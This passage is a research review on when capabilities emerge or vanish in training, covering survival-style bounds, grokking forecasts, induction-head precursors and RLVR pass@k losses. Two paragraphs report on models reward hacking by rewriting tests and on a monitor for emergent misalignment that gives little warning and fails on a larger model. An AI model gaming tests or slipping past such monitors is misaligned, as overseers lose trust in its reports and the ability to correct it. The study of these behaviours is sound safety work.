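Suppose the capability appears at step 300 in one of five runs and at step 500 in another. The other three end without it at steps 400, 600 and 600. At step 300, the estimated probability that a run still lacks the capability falls to 4/5, or 0.80. Only three runs remain under observation after step 400, so the success at step 500 lowers the estimate to 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53. The estimated chance of emergence by step 500 is 47%. Counting the run that ended at step 400 as a failure would give 40%, even though it might have gained the capability by step 500.

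Averaging only the successful runs, which gives 400 steps here, leaves out the three runs that went on for at least 400 steps without success. The average also depends on the budget, because a longer budget can include later successes.

In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) report both this average and a better one, the restricted mean. They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic for up to 50,000 steps and compared a standard design with modified ones. The restricted mean includes every run and counts each unsuccessful one as 50,000 steps.

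| Task and design | Successful runs | Average over successes | Restricted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, standard design | 8 of 25 | 37,350 | 45,952 |
| Subtraction, modified design | 1 of 10 | 7,200 | 45,720 |
| Addition, a variant of the modified design | 9 of 10 | 911 | 5,820 |

The two rows have almost equal restricted means, which count the failed runs as well as the successful ones. Among successful runs alone, the second row is five times as fast as the first, but nine of its ten runs failed. The restricted mean still understates the true average wait, because the failed runs would have needed more than 50,000 steps.

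Researchers can also exclude slow runs before computing any average. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) screened 508 runs of one task and kept the 24 with a long plateau followed by a clean, steady rise. That is reasonable for studying the rise itself, but the 24 runs cannot show how often runs succeed or how soon a typical one does. Sahasrabudhe's comparison of seeds includes only settings where all three seeds succeeded within 50,000 steps, which excludes a setting with a reported waiting time of 68,350 steps in the same paper. The comparison therefore probably understates the variation. Liao and Liang left out the documents in which the outdated value appeared only twice, because four of the five runs on them had not learned the task by step 12,000.

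One experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) handled this better. It fixed the model sizes and seeds in advance, reported all 190 runs, and listed three as unresolved when they reached the 5,000-epoch limit.

### What a set of clean runs rules out

Call a run clean if the capability did not appear in it. Suppose that each run has a chance p of showing the capability within a window of T steps. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is then

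(1 − p)^n.

If p is large, this result would be very unlikely. At 95% confidence, researchers can rule out every p that would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs | Largest chance of emergence still allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

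For large n, the bound is close to 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, for cases such as a drug that has caused no side effects so far.

One run without the capability provides almost no evidence about what another seed would do, even over the same number of steps. Ootani's three runs without it were compatible with any chance up to 63% that the capability would appear in a given run, so its later appearance in 3 of 10 runs did not contradict them.

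The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which is easy to get wrong. Hampton and colleagues' 25 standard runs combined five ways of splitting the data with five model seeds. If all 25 had been clean, the bound would have been 11% for fully independent runs. But if the data split alone decided the outcome, there would have been only five independent results, and the bound would have been 45%. In language-model fine-tuning, the runs usually share a starting model, so the bound applies only to that model.

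Evidence from failed runs also applies only to the training recipe used. In one of Ootani's experiments, a small network failed in all ten runs when the training data covered about 8% of the possible problems. With 40% coverage, the same network learned the task in all five runs. The ten failures were good evidence about training with 8% coverage, but they didn't show that the network was too small to learn the task.

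### Longer training with a constant hazard

The bound covers only the first T steps. To extend it, researchers have to assume something about the hazard after step T, because clean runs contain no data past that point. Without such an assumption, the capability could be certain to appear at step T + 1, and no number of clean runs would rule that out.

The simplest assumption is that the hazard stays constant. This would fit a model that learns nothing until it happens to find a correct answer, with the same small chance at every step. The chance of staying clean through m windows is then (1 − p)^m, and the bound becomes

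chance of emergence by step mT ≤ 1 − 0.05^(m/n).

For ten runs without the capability, this gives 26% by T, 45% by 2T, 78% by 5T and 95% by 10T. So ten such runs of 500 steps are compatible with a capability that appears in 95% of runs by step 5,000.

If the hazard is constant, the bounds depend only on the total number of steps, so ten clean runs of 500 steps give the same bounds as one clean run of 5,000. Lowering the upper bound on the chance of emergence by step 5,000 to 5% would take 59 clean runs of 5,000 steps or 585 clean runs of 500, and hardly anyone can afford either for a large language model.

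### When the hazard rises

If the hazard were constant, the standard deviation of waiting times would equal their mean, and many runs would succeed early. Grokking experiments show much less variation. All 25 of Hampton and colleagues' standard two-layer models succeeded, after 18,368 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 5,303, or 29% of the mean. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) repeated ten settings with five seeds each and found a median ratio of 8%. Sahasrabudhe's most variable setting reached 71%, still below the 100% expected under a constant hazard. In most of these experiments, hardly any runs succeed early and then most succeed within a fairly short period, which means the hazard rises.

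We would expect this if a model has to make gradual progress before the score moves. The one-parameter model of the wait described earlier has no randomness, so its hazard is zero until the moment of escape.

Assuming a constant hazard can then give a bound that is far too low. Mehendale and Chopra also trained 30 transformers with different seeds on modular addition. Of these, 29 reached 95% accuracy, the earliest at step 6,500 and the latest at step 21,000, and one had not done so when training ended at step 25,000. If they had stopped at step 6,000, none of the 30 runs would have reached 95% accuracy, and the bound for those 6,000 steps would have been a reasonable 10%. Extended to 25,000 steps with a constant hazard, the bound would have been 34%, but 97% of the runs had reached that accuracy by then.

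Something similar probably happened in the tool-switching experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, where none of 30 runs learned the skill on the normal budget. If the hazard were constant, a run would have at most a 33% chance of success with four times the budget and 55% with eight times. In fact, 15 of 20 runs with budgets in that range succeeded. Even if every run had a 55% chance, 15 or more successes would occur only about 6% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the 30 transformers provide, but it comes from reinforcement learning on language models.

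One way to allow for a rising hazard is to let it grow as a power of time, t^(k−1). The bound then becomes

chance of emergence by step mT ≤ 1 − 0.05^(m^k/n).

With k = 1 the hazard is constant, and with k = 2 it grows in proportion to the number of steps. The table gives the bounds after ten runs of length T without the capability.

| Training continues to | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 2 | k = 3 |
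|---|---|---|---|
| T | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 2T | 45% | 70% | 91% |
| 3T | 59% | 93% | over 99% |
| 5T | 78% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Standard deviation of the wait, as a share of its mean | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The last row helps in choosing k. Sahasrabudhe's median was 31%, which is closest to the column for k = 3. If reasoning skills behave like that, ten runs of 500 steps without the capability put almost no limit on the chance that it appears by step 1,000. This is uncertain, because most of these measurements come from tiny networks on artificial tasks. Still, extending the bound with a constant hazard requires a reason to expect one.

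If the hazard rises, a fixed amount of computing time is also better used on one long run than on several short ones. With k = 2, a single clean run of length 10T limits the chance of emergence by step T to 3%, while ten clean runs of length T limit it only to 26%. The long clean run is stronger evidence because it includes later steps, when emergence is more likely.

### Runs that may never succeed

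Some seeds may never succeed, although the case for one long run assumes that they all would eventually. In the third row of the table from Hampton and colleagues, nine runs learned the task after about 900 steps on average, and the tenth had still not learned it after 50,000. It is unlikely that the tenth was just slower than the others. In the addition experiments by Zhao, Qin and colleagues, models with only one layer added numbers of the practised lengths perfectly but failed on the longer numbers, whatever the model's width.

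Let q be the share of seeds that can ever succeed, and F(t) the chance that one of these has succeeded by step t. For a seed picked at random, the chance of emergence by step t is

q × F(t),

which can never exceed q. If half of all seeds can never succeed, the chance stays at or below 50% however long training continues. With a constant hazard in the other half, ten clean runs of length T would then allow a 50% chance of emergence by 10T instead of 95%. Statisticians call this a cure model, because in medicine the patients who never die of the disease are the ones who have been cured.

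If no run shows the capability during the observation window, the results cannot determine q, the share of runs that would eventually succeed. Ten such runs are consistent with both q = 0, where the capability is out of reach, and q = 1, where every run would have succeeded a little later. The survival curve, which tracks the share of runs still without the capability, stays flat until a run succeeds. If it falls early and then stays level for much longer than the successful runs took, the remaining runs may well be unable to succeed. If the successes come late in the window, the remaining runs are probably slow.

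In Hampton and colleagues' standard one-layer runs, the eight successes came at step 37,350 on average, in a window of 50,000 steps. If runs that had not yet succeeded had the same chance of succeeding at every step, that average would have been slightly below 25,000. The chance was therefore apparently still rising when training stopped, and many of the other 17 runs might have succeeded with more steps. The subtraction runs had one success at step 7,200 and none in the remaining 42,800 steps, but a single success is too little evidence to show that they follow a different pattern.

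Mehendale and Chopra describe seven transformers as never grokking, meaning they did not grok within the training budget. Six of the seven had weaker weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights. In the other type of network they tested, a tenfold increase in weight decay cut the time to grokking from about 10,100 steps to 2,300, so those six transformers may only have needed more time.

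If some seeds can never succeed, relying on a single long run is risky because it may have started from one of them. If half of all seeds can never succeed, one run will fail to develop the capability half the time, even with unlimited training. Three runs will all fail 12.5% of the time, and five runs will all fail about 3% of the time.

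## Can measurements inside the model show that a capability is coming?

Measurements inside the model might distinguish runs that are learning slowly from runs that can never succeed, even while every score is still near zero. If they can, a short observation window could support much stronger claims.

There is good reason to look inside the model for signs of a coming capability, because the model can improve while its score stays flat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a model whose probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 45% on every test question. Its accuracy can still stay at zero, as long as one wrong answer remains slightly more probable each time.

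*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a progress measure as a quantity computed from a model's internals that changes continuously while a mechanism forms, and so can change before the model's behaviour does. In the best-known case, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small network does modular addition. They found that the circuit responsible grew gradually during the long plateau before accuracy on new sums jumped.

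Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured how far ahead the internals can be. They trained 20 small networks on modular addition and watched a stretch from update 4,500 to 12,000, which they had fixed in advance. The training loss varied by less than 8% over that stretch, while accuracy on new sums went from zero to above 90%. At intervals, they took the network's hidden layer as it stood and fitted a fresh output layer to it, using only the training sums. This refitted version reached 90% on new sums more than 3,000 updates before the network itself. The hidden layer already contained what the task required, but the network's own output layer could not yet use it. (Their training method makes every update the same length, however small the gradient, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. Ordinary methods may behave differently.)

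### When an early signal counts as a forecast

Many things happen before a capability appears, but most of them don't predict it. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained 180 small transformers on multiplication and related tasks, and 179 of them grokked. The signal under study was synchronisation, the point at which many of a network's units respond to the same underlying pattern in the answers. Synchronisation usually came before grokking, but memorisation of the training examples did so in all 179 runs, and by a wider average margin. Every run of a given task had memorised its examples by the same checkpoint, so memorisation could not explain why some of those runs grokked sooner than others.

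Synchronisation was hardly a better predictor. The rank correlation between its time and the time of grokking was 0.18, where 1 means the runs came in the same order on both and 0 means the orders were unrelated. In eight of nine tasks, the gap between the two events varied more between seeds than the grokking time did, so predicting the average grokking time for every run would have been more accurate than adding the average gap to each run's synchronisation time. An earlier version of the paper claimed that synchronisation causes grokking and predicts it early, but Sivasankar withdrew both claims.

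*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) sets requirements for a real forecast. Before scoring any runs, researchers must define the event by an absolute threshold and fix the signal level that counts as an alarm. The lead time is the number of steps from alarm to event. Researchers also need negative runs, in which the capability never appears, because otherwise an alarm that goes off in every run would look perfect. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs that set off the alarm.

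The meaning of an alarm in a negative run depends on why the capability didn't appear. The run may have ended too early, in which case the alarm can be correct, because the capability might have appeared soon afterward. Another run may have settled on a wrong solution that blocks the right one. Howe also creates negative runs in which the capability is impossible from the start, for example by removing from the data everything that would reward it. These runs are the most useful because researchers know that any alarm is false without having to train for longer.

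### Forecasting induction heads

Howe's main experiment concerns induction heads, circuits that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Marlow Finch" and later "Marlow" again, an induction head makes "Finch" the likely next word. In a small transformer, this takes two attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, records at each word which word came before it. A head in the second layer can then find the word that followed the earlier "Marlow" and copy it.

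Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which sequences often repeat. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their seed. The other 15 could not form induction heads, because ten saw the language without repetition and five had only one layer. The capability counted as present once, in two tests in a row, the model was better at predicting repeated text by 2 nats, which corresponds to a probability about seven times as high.

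All 30 able models passed this threshold for emergence, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. This happened before emergence in all 30 models, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to emergence. The alarm's timing also predicted the order in which the models acquired the capability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. It never went off in the 15 blocked runs.

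The previous-token head came first, as expected, because the induction head depends on it. The gap between the two was nearly the same in every run, between 825 and 1,125 steps, which makes a forecast possible. Howe used 15 seeds to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the emergence time of all 15 remaining seeds. Without the alarm, Howe could only have narrowed emergence to a range of 1,750 steps.

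The training loss ranked the runs equally well, also at 0.977, though Howe chose its threshold after seeing the results. But it led by only 50 steps, because the loss drops when the jump is already under way. A rank correlation alone is therefore little evidence that a signal gives useful warning, and Howe now reports the lead alongside it. The first small improvements in copying repeated text did not predict the timing (−0.03).

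Howe then fixed the whole rule in a public record and applied it to new runs. The interval contained all 10 emergence times with a wider model and less repetition in the data, and 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. The rule raised no false alarms in six more blocked runs.

### How the rule broke

The earlier blocked runs were easy to recognise because, without repetition in the data, a previous-token head had no use and its score never rose above 0.061. To make blocked runs harder to recognise, Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous word helps predict the next one even when nothing repeats. The previous-token head then formed in all models, including those that could never learn induction. The alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, at steps between 650 and 4,400.

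As a fix specified beforehand, Howe raised the alarm only if the previous-token score and an early improvement in copying both passed their thresholds in the same test. This combined signal gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten able runs, it predicted the order of emergence perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Neither signal was reliable alone, as the copying signal also gave brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs.

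In Howe's language experiments, the suitable alarm did not go off in any of the 33 blocked runs. By the formula for clean runs given earlier, its false-alarm rate could still be almost 9%, or 26% based on the ten difficult cases alone.

The fixed lead of 975 steps broke too. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Howe then looked at 80 runs with different settings and noticed that the alarm came at roughly the same fraction of the way to emergence, with a median of 0.843. Turned round, this gives

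emergence time ≈ 1.19 × precursor time.

Howe found this rule in existing data, so it needed a test on new runs. Five runs at a new learning rate all fell inside the range fixed in advance, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor time. This is encouraging, but five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

The new rule is more general but less precise. If the precursor appears at step 5,000, the rule predicts emergence at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800, more than four times as wide as the old range. The precursor can confirm that a capability is near, but its absence hardly extends the observation window. Even if the same rule held for reasoning skills, a run with no precursor by step 500 would only suggest that the skill will not appear before about step 555.

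Howe's study also covers 466 grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on recognising handwritten digits. Forecasts did even worse when moved between these tasks, and alarm thresholds fitted to one did not work on the other. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave 10,400 steps of warning in ordinary runs, but it failed when Howe changed the training method so that the size of the weights was no longer tied to when grokking happened. Another signal at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it went off in new blocked runs and turned out to reflect mostly Howe's changes to the training.

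### ILDR, a geometric detector

Howe's precursor works only if researchers already know which circuit to look for. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a detector of grokking that needs no such knowledge. It takes the network's internal representation of each held-out example, which is a point in a space with many dimensions, and groups these points by their correct answer. The inter/intra-class distance ratio is

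ILDR = (mean squared distance between group centres) / (mean squared distance of points from their own centre + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. When the network treats examples with the same answer alike and keeps different answers apart, the ratio is high. The alarm goes off when it reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

In eight runs of modular multiplication that differed only in their seed, the alarm always came before grokking, by an average of 950 steps with a standard deviation of 250. Predicting grokking 950 steps after the alarm would have missed by about 250 steps. Predicting the average grokking time for every run would have missed by about 470, so the alarm helped predict the timing. But in another set of five runs, the lead ranged from 200 to 2,000 steps, and using the alarm reduced the error only slightly, from about 720 steps to about 600.

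The alarm's lead over grokking ranged from 9% to 73% of the time to grokking, depending on the task. The lead was largest on a task about combining permutations, where the alarm came at step 5,400 and grokking at step 20,200. When Golwala trained on half of all possible problems, the lead fell to zero, and with 40% the alarm came 500 steps after grokking. The alarm also does not mean that training can safely stop, because 200 steps later accuracy was 99.3% in one run and 7.1% in another.

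Golwala also cut weight decay to a tenth at the moment of the alarm, which delayed grokking from about step 5,600 to step 16,300 on average. Golwala takes this as a hint that ILDR tracks a condition behind grokking, but the evidence is weak because Golwala did not test the same change at any other step. The result does show that the time from alarm to capability depends on the training settings used after the alarm. A larger gap is that the study included no runs designed so that grokking could not occur, so ILDR's false-alarm rate is unknown.

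During some plateaus, there may be little change for progress measures to detect. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* tested two established kinds of progress measure on a network learning to tell whether two numbers have the same parity. The better one changed only about 50 epochs before the test loss did, after a plateau of thousands of epochs. A different method gave a signal about 4,000 epochs before grokking. The researchers copied the training state at many points, changed the weight decay for 500 epochs in each copy, and recorded how much sooner or later the copy grokked. Late in the plateau, larger changes in weight decay began to produce consistently larger shifts in timing. This suggests that something in the training had settled long before the score moved. But the method cannot forecast grokking, because researchers have to train each copy until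 it groks to get the result.

### What exists for reinforcement learning on language models

No published study appears to have extended Howe's work on induction heads to a reasoning skill in a large language model. Howe's evidence comes from one capability with a well-understood circuit, in two-layer models small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card, and one author designed, ran and scored all the experiments. Larger public models offer partial support. In seven sets of saved checkpoints from the Pythia and OLMo families, the previous-token head formed before the model could copy repeated text. But with only one run per setting, these checkpoints cannot show whether the head's formation predicts when copying will emerge.

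The method may also not carry over to RLVR. A network that is about to grok gets a training signal from every example during the plateau, so its internals can improve while the test score stays flat. In RLVR, a model that never succeeds gets no such signal, so there may be no hidden progress to measure. An exception is when easier problems in the mixture keep improving the model's individual steps, as in the theory of Huang and colleagues.

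The closest thing to a tested forecast in this setting uses only the model's behaviour. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts when a model learning to program will mostly be reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a trick such as rewriting the tests. It defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts do this. For each problem, its simulator tracks the probabilities that the model answers correctly, hacks or does something else, and it learns from earlier runs how each update shifts them. After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset for eight new training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe.

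This result shows that researchers can forecast when some behaviours will become common. But the simulator starts from how often the model already shows each behaviour, and if the measured rate is zero, it substitutes a small positive number. For a skill like the one in DELTA, with no success in 128 attempts, the forecast would depend heavily on that arbitrary number, because a skill takes longer to emerge when its initial chance of success is lower.

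Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used internal measurements to detect emergent misalignment in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Every 10 steps, they measured how far the model's internal activity had moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and used this to estimate the share of harmful answers. Their monitor flagged 98% of the checkpoints at which that share exceeded 6%, and raised no alarm in the 12 test runs that stayed below it.

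The monitor detects misalignment very well, but it gave almost no advance warning. In 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The calibration was also fragile. A nonlinear version of the monitor, fitted to the smaller models, missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and still missed 16% after being refitted on that model's own runs. The training was supervised, and Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether the same measurements would work in reinforcement learning.

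Work on RLVR has mostly extrapolated gains that are already visible. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* reports that most weights moved along nearly straight lines in all 13 settings tested. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, used this regularity to skip most of a run. For each block of weights, they found the main direction of change in the first 75 of 500 steps and continued it in a straight line. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 48.2% on the mathematics test and reached 71.6% by extrapolation, compared with 71.5% after full training. The model extrapolated to step 100 already scored 67.8%, so most of the gain came early. The method extends changes that have already begun, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it could predict a skill the model has not started to learn.

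Internal measurements can also miss an improvement. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could detect arithmetic errors from a model's internal activity. The classifier's accuracy stayed flat throughout training, while the model got better at answering correctly on the first try. Sivasankar found the same problem in small networks. When the analysis listed the possible answers in an unsuitable order, the synchronisation signal often appeared only after grokking.

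Other studies track internal features during reinforcement learning, including *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* and the tic-tac-toe work in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026). They describe what changed but do not predict when a skill will appear.

A direct test could start from the late jump that Sun and colleagues found in DELTA. It would need many runs with different seeds, plus control runs in which the model cannot learn the puzzle. Runs that failed, such as those without the warm-up, would not be suitable controls because the model might have learned the puzzle with more training. At the rate of compute use DELTA reports, 30 runs of 1,000 steps each would take roughly 35,000 GPU-hours. Choosing what to measure is harder, because nobody has identified the circuit that solves these puzzles. The theory of Huang and colleagues suggests one candidate, the model's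 accuracy on single steps of a solution, which researchers could track without looking inside the model.

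## Which abilities are gained early in training and lost later?

A model can lose an ability it gained earlier in training, and its usual score may keep rising as it does. The clearest examples come from tests that give a model many attempts at each problem. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 140 steps. Each step used 1,024 problems with eight rollouts each, so the run made about 20 passes over the data and used more than a million rollouts, about 30 times as many as Dang and Ngo used in 500 steps.

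One of their runs used a variant of RLVR that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones, in order to preserve variety. These are its scores on OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad problems, and MinervaMath, a set of 272 university-level problems in mathematics and science:

| Step | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | MinervaMath, pass@1 | MinervaMath, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
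| 0 | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 35 | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| 70 | 37.3% | 74.9% | 37.6% | 78.3% |
| 140 | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |

On OlympiadBench, the first 35 steps brought 78% of the gain in pass@1 but only 23% of the loss in pass@256. With the standard recipe, the later steps gained even less pass@1 relative to the pass@256 they lost. Between steps 35 and 140, average pass@1 on the two tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A plot of pass@1 alone would have shown a plateau and hidden this decline.

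Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of five problems and a 2% chance of solving each of five others. If training raises the first chance to 80% and lowers the second to 0.1%, pass@1 rises from 21% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from over 99% to 61%.

The trained model is clearly better for someone who will read only one answer. The loss matters when a program can check many attempts and pick out a correct one, and in further reinforcement learning, which requires occasional successes.

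### Counting the problems gained and lost

A pass@256 score can stay the same even when a model becomes able to solve some problems and stops solving others, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compare models problem by problem in *The Invisible Leash?*. A problem counts as gained if only the trained model solves it within the allowed attempts, and as lost if only the starting model does. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for 300 steps with DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, and gave it 256 attempts at each OlympiadBench problem.

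| Step | Problems gained | Problems lost | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 88.0% |
| 30 | 13 | 22 | 86.7% |
| 120 | 13 | 23 | 86.5% |
| 210 | 9 | 44 | 82.8% |
| 300 | 5 | 61 | 79.7% |

Most of the damage came after step 120. By that step, 23 problems had been lost and 13 gained. If training had changed nothing, chance alone would make gains and losses equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time. A study that stopped there would therefore have had only weak evidence of any loss. By step 300, 61 problems had been lost and 5 gained, which luck cannot explain.

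The model ended with lower scores than it started with on five of the six mathematics tests, and its score on the sixth did not change. Wu and colleagues also report temporary gains on AIME 2025 and MinervaMath, but at its peak on each test the model solved only one more problem than at the start, which is too little to count as an ability gained and then lost.

The three harder tests used by Chen, Zheng and colleagues contained 976 problems in total. The starting model solved 711 of them within 256 attempts and failed the other 265. After 14 steps of standard training, the model solved 70 of those 265. By step 140, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 it had solved at the start.

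To judge such changes, they ask what would happen if the chance of success on a problem had stayed the same. Each correct answer would then be equally likely to turn up before or after training. The probability that all c correct answers turn up afterwards is

(256/512) × (255/511) × … × ((257 − c)/(513 − c)),

or roughly (1/2)^c. This comes to 50% for one correct answer and 3% for five. Of the 38 problems gained by the end, 21 rested on a single correct answer and only three had five or more. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five correct answers before training. The losses are therefore well established, and the gains much less so. Giving the starting model a second set of 256 attempts would show directly how many problems seem to be gained by luck.

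The raw counts also understate how well reinforcement learning taught the model to solve new problems, because the starting model had already solved 711 problems and had only 265 left to gain. The final model solved 14% of those 265 and lost 21% of the 711. A "lost" problem may still be solvable, since a model with a small chance of success can fail all 256 attempts.

### How training on one problem can cost another

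Chen, Zheng and colleagues blame what they call overtraining, which means continuing to train on a problem after it has nothing more to contribute to the score of interest. If the chance of success is p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

times as much. For k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is zero and less than a trillionth when p is 1/8. One correct rollout out of eight therefore suggests that pass@256 on that problem can hardly improve. Training nevertheless keeps making the model's favourite solutions more probable, at the expense of rarer ones.

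They tested this by updating the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, but their setup gives each wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes that answer less probable. Pass@256 rose above its starting level on the harder tests. When they trained only on problems with more successes, pass@256 tended to fall, with larger drops at higher success rates.

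The paper's proposed method gives most weight to problems the model fails in all eight attempts and ignores those it solves four or more times. After the same 140 steps, pass@256 was at or above its starting level on all four tests, although pass@1 on OlympiadBench reached only 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. So training for 140 steps does not have to cause the loss of rare solutions. This evidence comes from one training set and a single run per method.

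Overtraining explains why the extra updates do no good, but the lost problems were in the tests and not in the training data. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, offer an explanation of how the damage spreads. When the model trains on answer y to problem x, the log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

η × K × A.

Here η is the learning rate, A is positive if the update reinforces y and negative if it discourages y, and K measures how similar the gradients for the two answers are. If K is negative, reinforcing a correct answer to one problem makes the correct answer to the other problem less likely. Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference.

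In these experiments, pass@1 rose throughout training, while pass@256 fell below its starting level after about 300 steps and kept falling. The model also became less and less likely to produce correct solutions that the starting model had written. Pairs of checkpoints with stronger interference between them also showed a larger drop in pass@128.

This suggests interference, but a model that changes its writing style will also assign lower probabilities to its old solutions, even if it still solves the same problems. A change in style doesn't fully explain the correlation with pass@128, though that correlation doesn't prove that interference caused the losses.

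A comparison by Wu and colleagues shows that further training does not always cause such a loss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of problems with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO. DAPO produced a net loss on four of six tests, while supervised fine-tuning produced none. On MinervaMath, the DAPO model scored higher than the supervised fine-tuned model with one attempt (40.8% compared with 36.0%) but lower with 256 attempts (55.2% compared with 66.9%). The starting model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts.

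### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the base model matches or outperforms the model trained with reinforcement learning when both get enough attempts. On AIME, they reported a decline at 1,024 attempts (k = 1,024). They concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but doesn't enable it to solve new ones.

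A report from NVIDIA seems to suggest the opposite. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, in eight successive runs totalling about 16,000 GPU-hours. Scores rose by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

These gains are compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding, because the mathematics and programming scores are pass@1, averaged over 16 attempts. They show that the model became more reliable, but not whether it can solve problems that the starting model could not solve in a thousand attempts. Some of the gain on puzzles came from format, because the starting model put its answers in a box instead of the requested tags and so scored poorly even on easy arithmetic.

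Wu and colleagues tested two models from the same NVIDIA series, giving each between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem depending on the test. The second version gained the ability to solve 48 problems and lost the ability to solve 175. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first version succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model was ahead with one attempt, at 28% compared with 4%, but behind after 1,024 attempts, at 30% compared with 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested, so training did expand what it could solve in some areas.

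The starting model had already solved 1,411 of the 1,547 mathematics problems, leaving only 136 to gain. The second version gained 9 of those 136, or 7%, and lost 62 of the 1,411, or 4%. Larger models also lost less. A 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model gained 16 problems and lost 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) suggest that each side describes part of training. They applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model not previously trained on worked reasoning. Pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening. After 3,600 steps, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 with a single attempt.

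This is the best evidence in the dispute that the range of problems a model can solve can grow early in training and then stop growing. But the growth may have appeared to stop because the test was too easy to show further gains. Some of the early gains may also have come from longer answers, since Tang and colleagues doubled the permitted length every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens up to 64,000. And they tracked pass@1024 only during early training, so they could have missed a later decline.

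| Model | Length of training | Tests | Attempts per problem | Change in what it could solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 300 steps | mathematics | 256 | fell on five of six tests |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 140 steps, about 20 passes | mathematics | 256 | fell on all four tests |
| NVIDIA, 1.5 billion, second version | about 16,000 GPU-hours in NVIDIA's report | mathematics, science, code, facts and puzzles | 1,024 to 16,384 | 48 problems gained, 175 lost |
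| Ring-Zero, 1 trillion | 3,600 steps | mathematics | 1,024 | rose, then levelled off |

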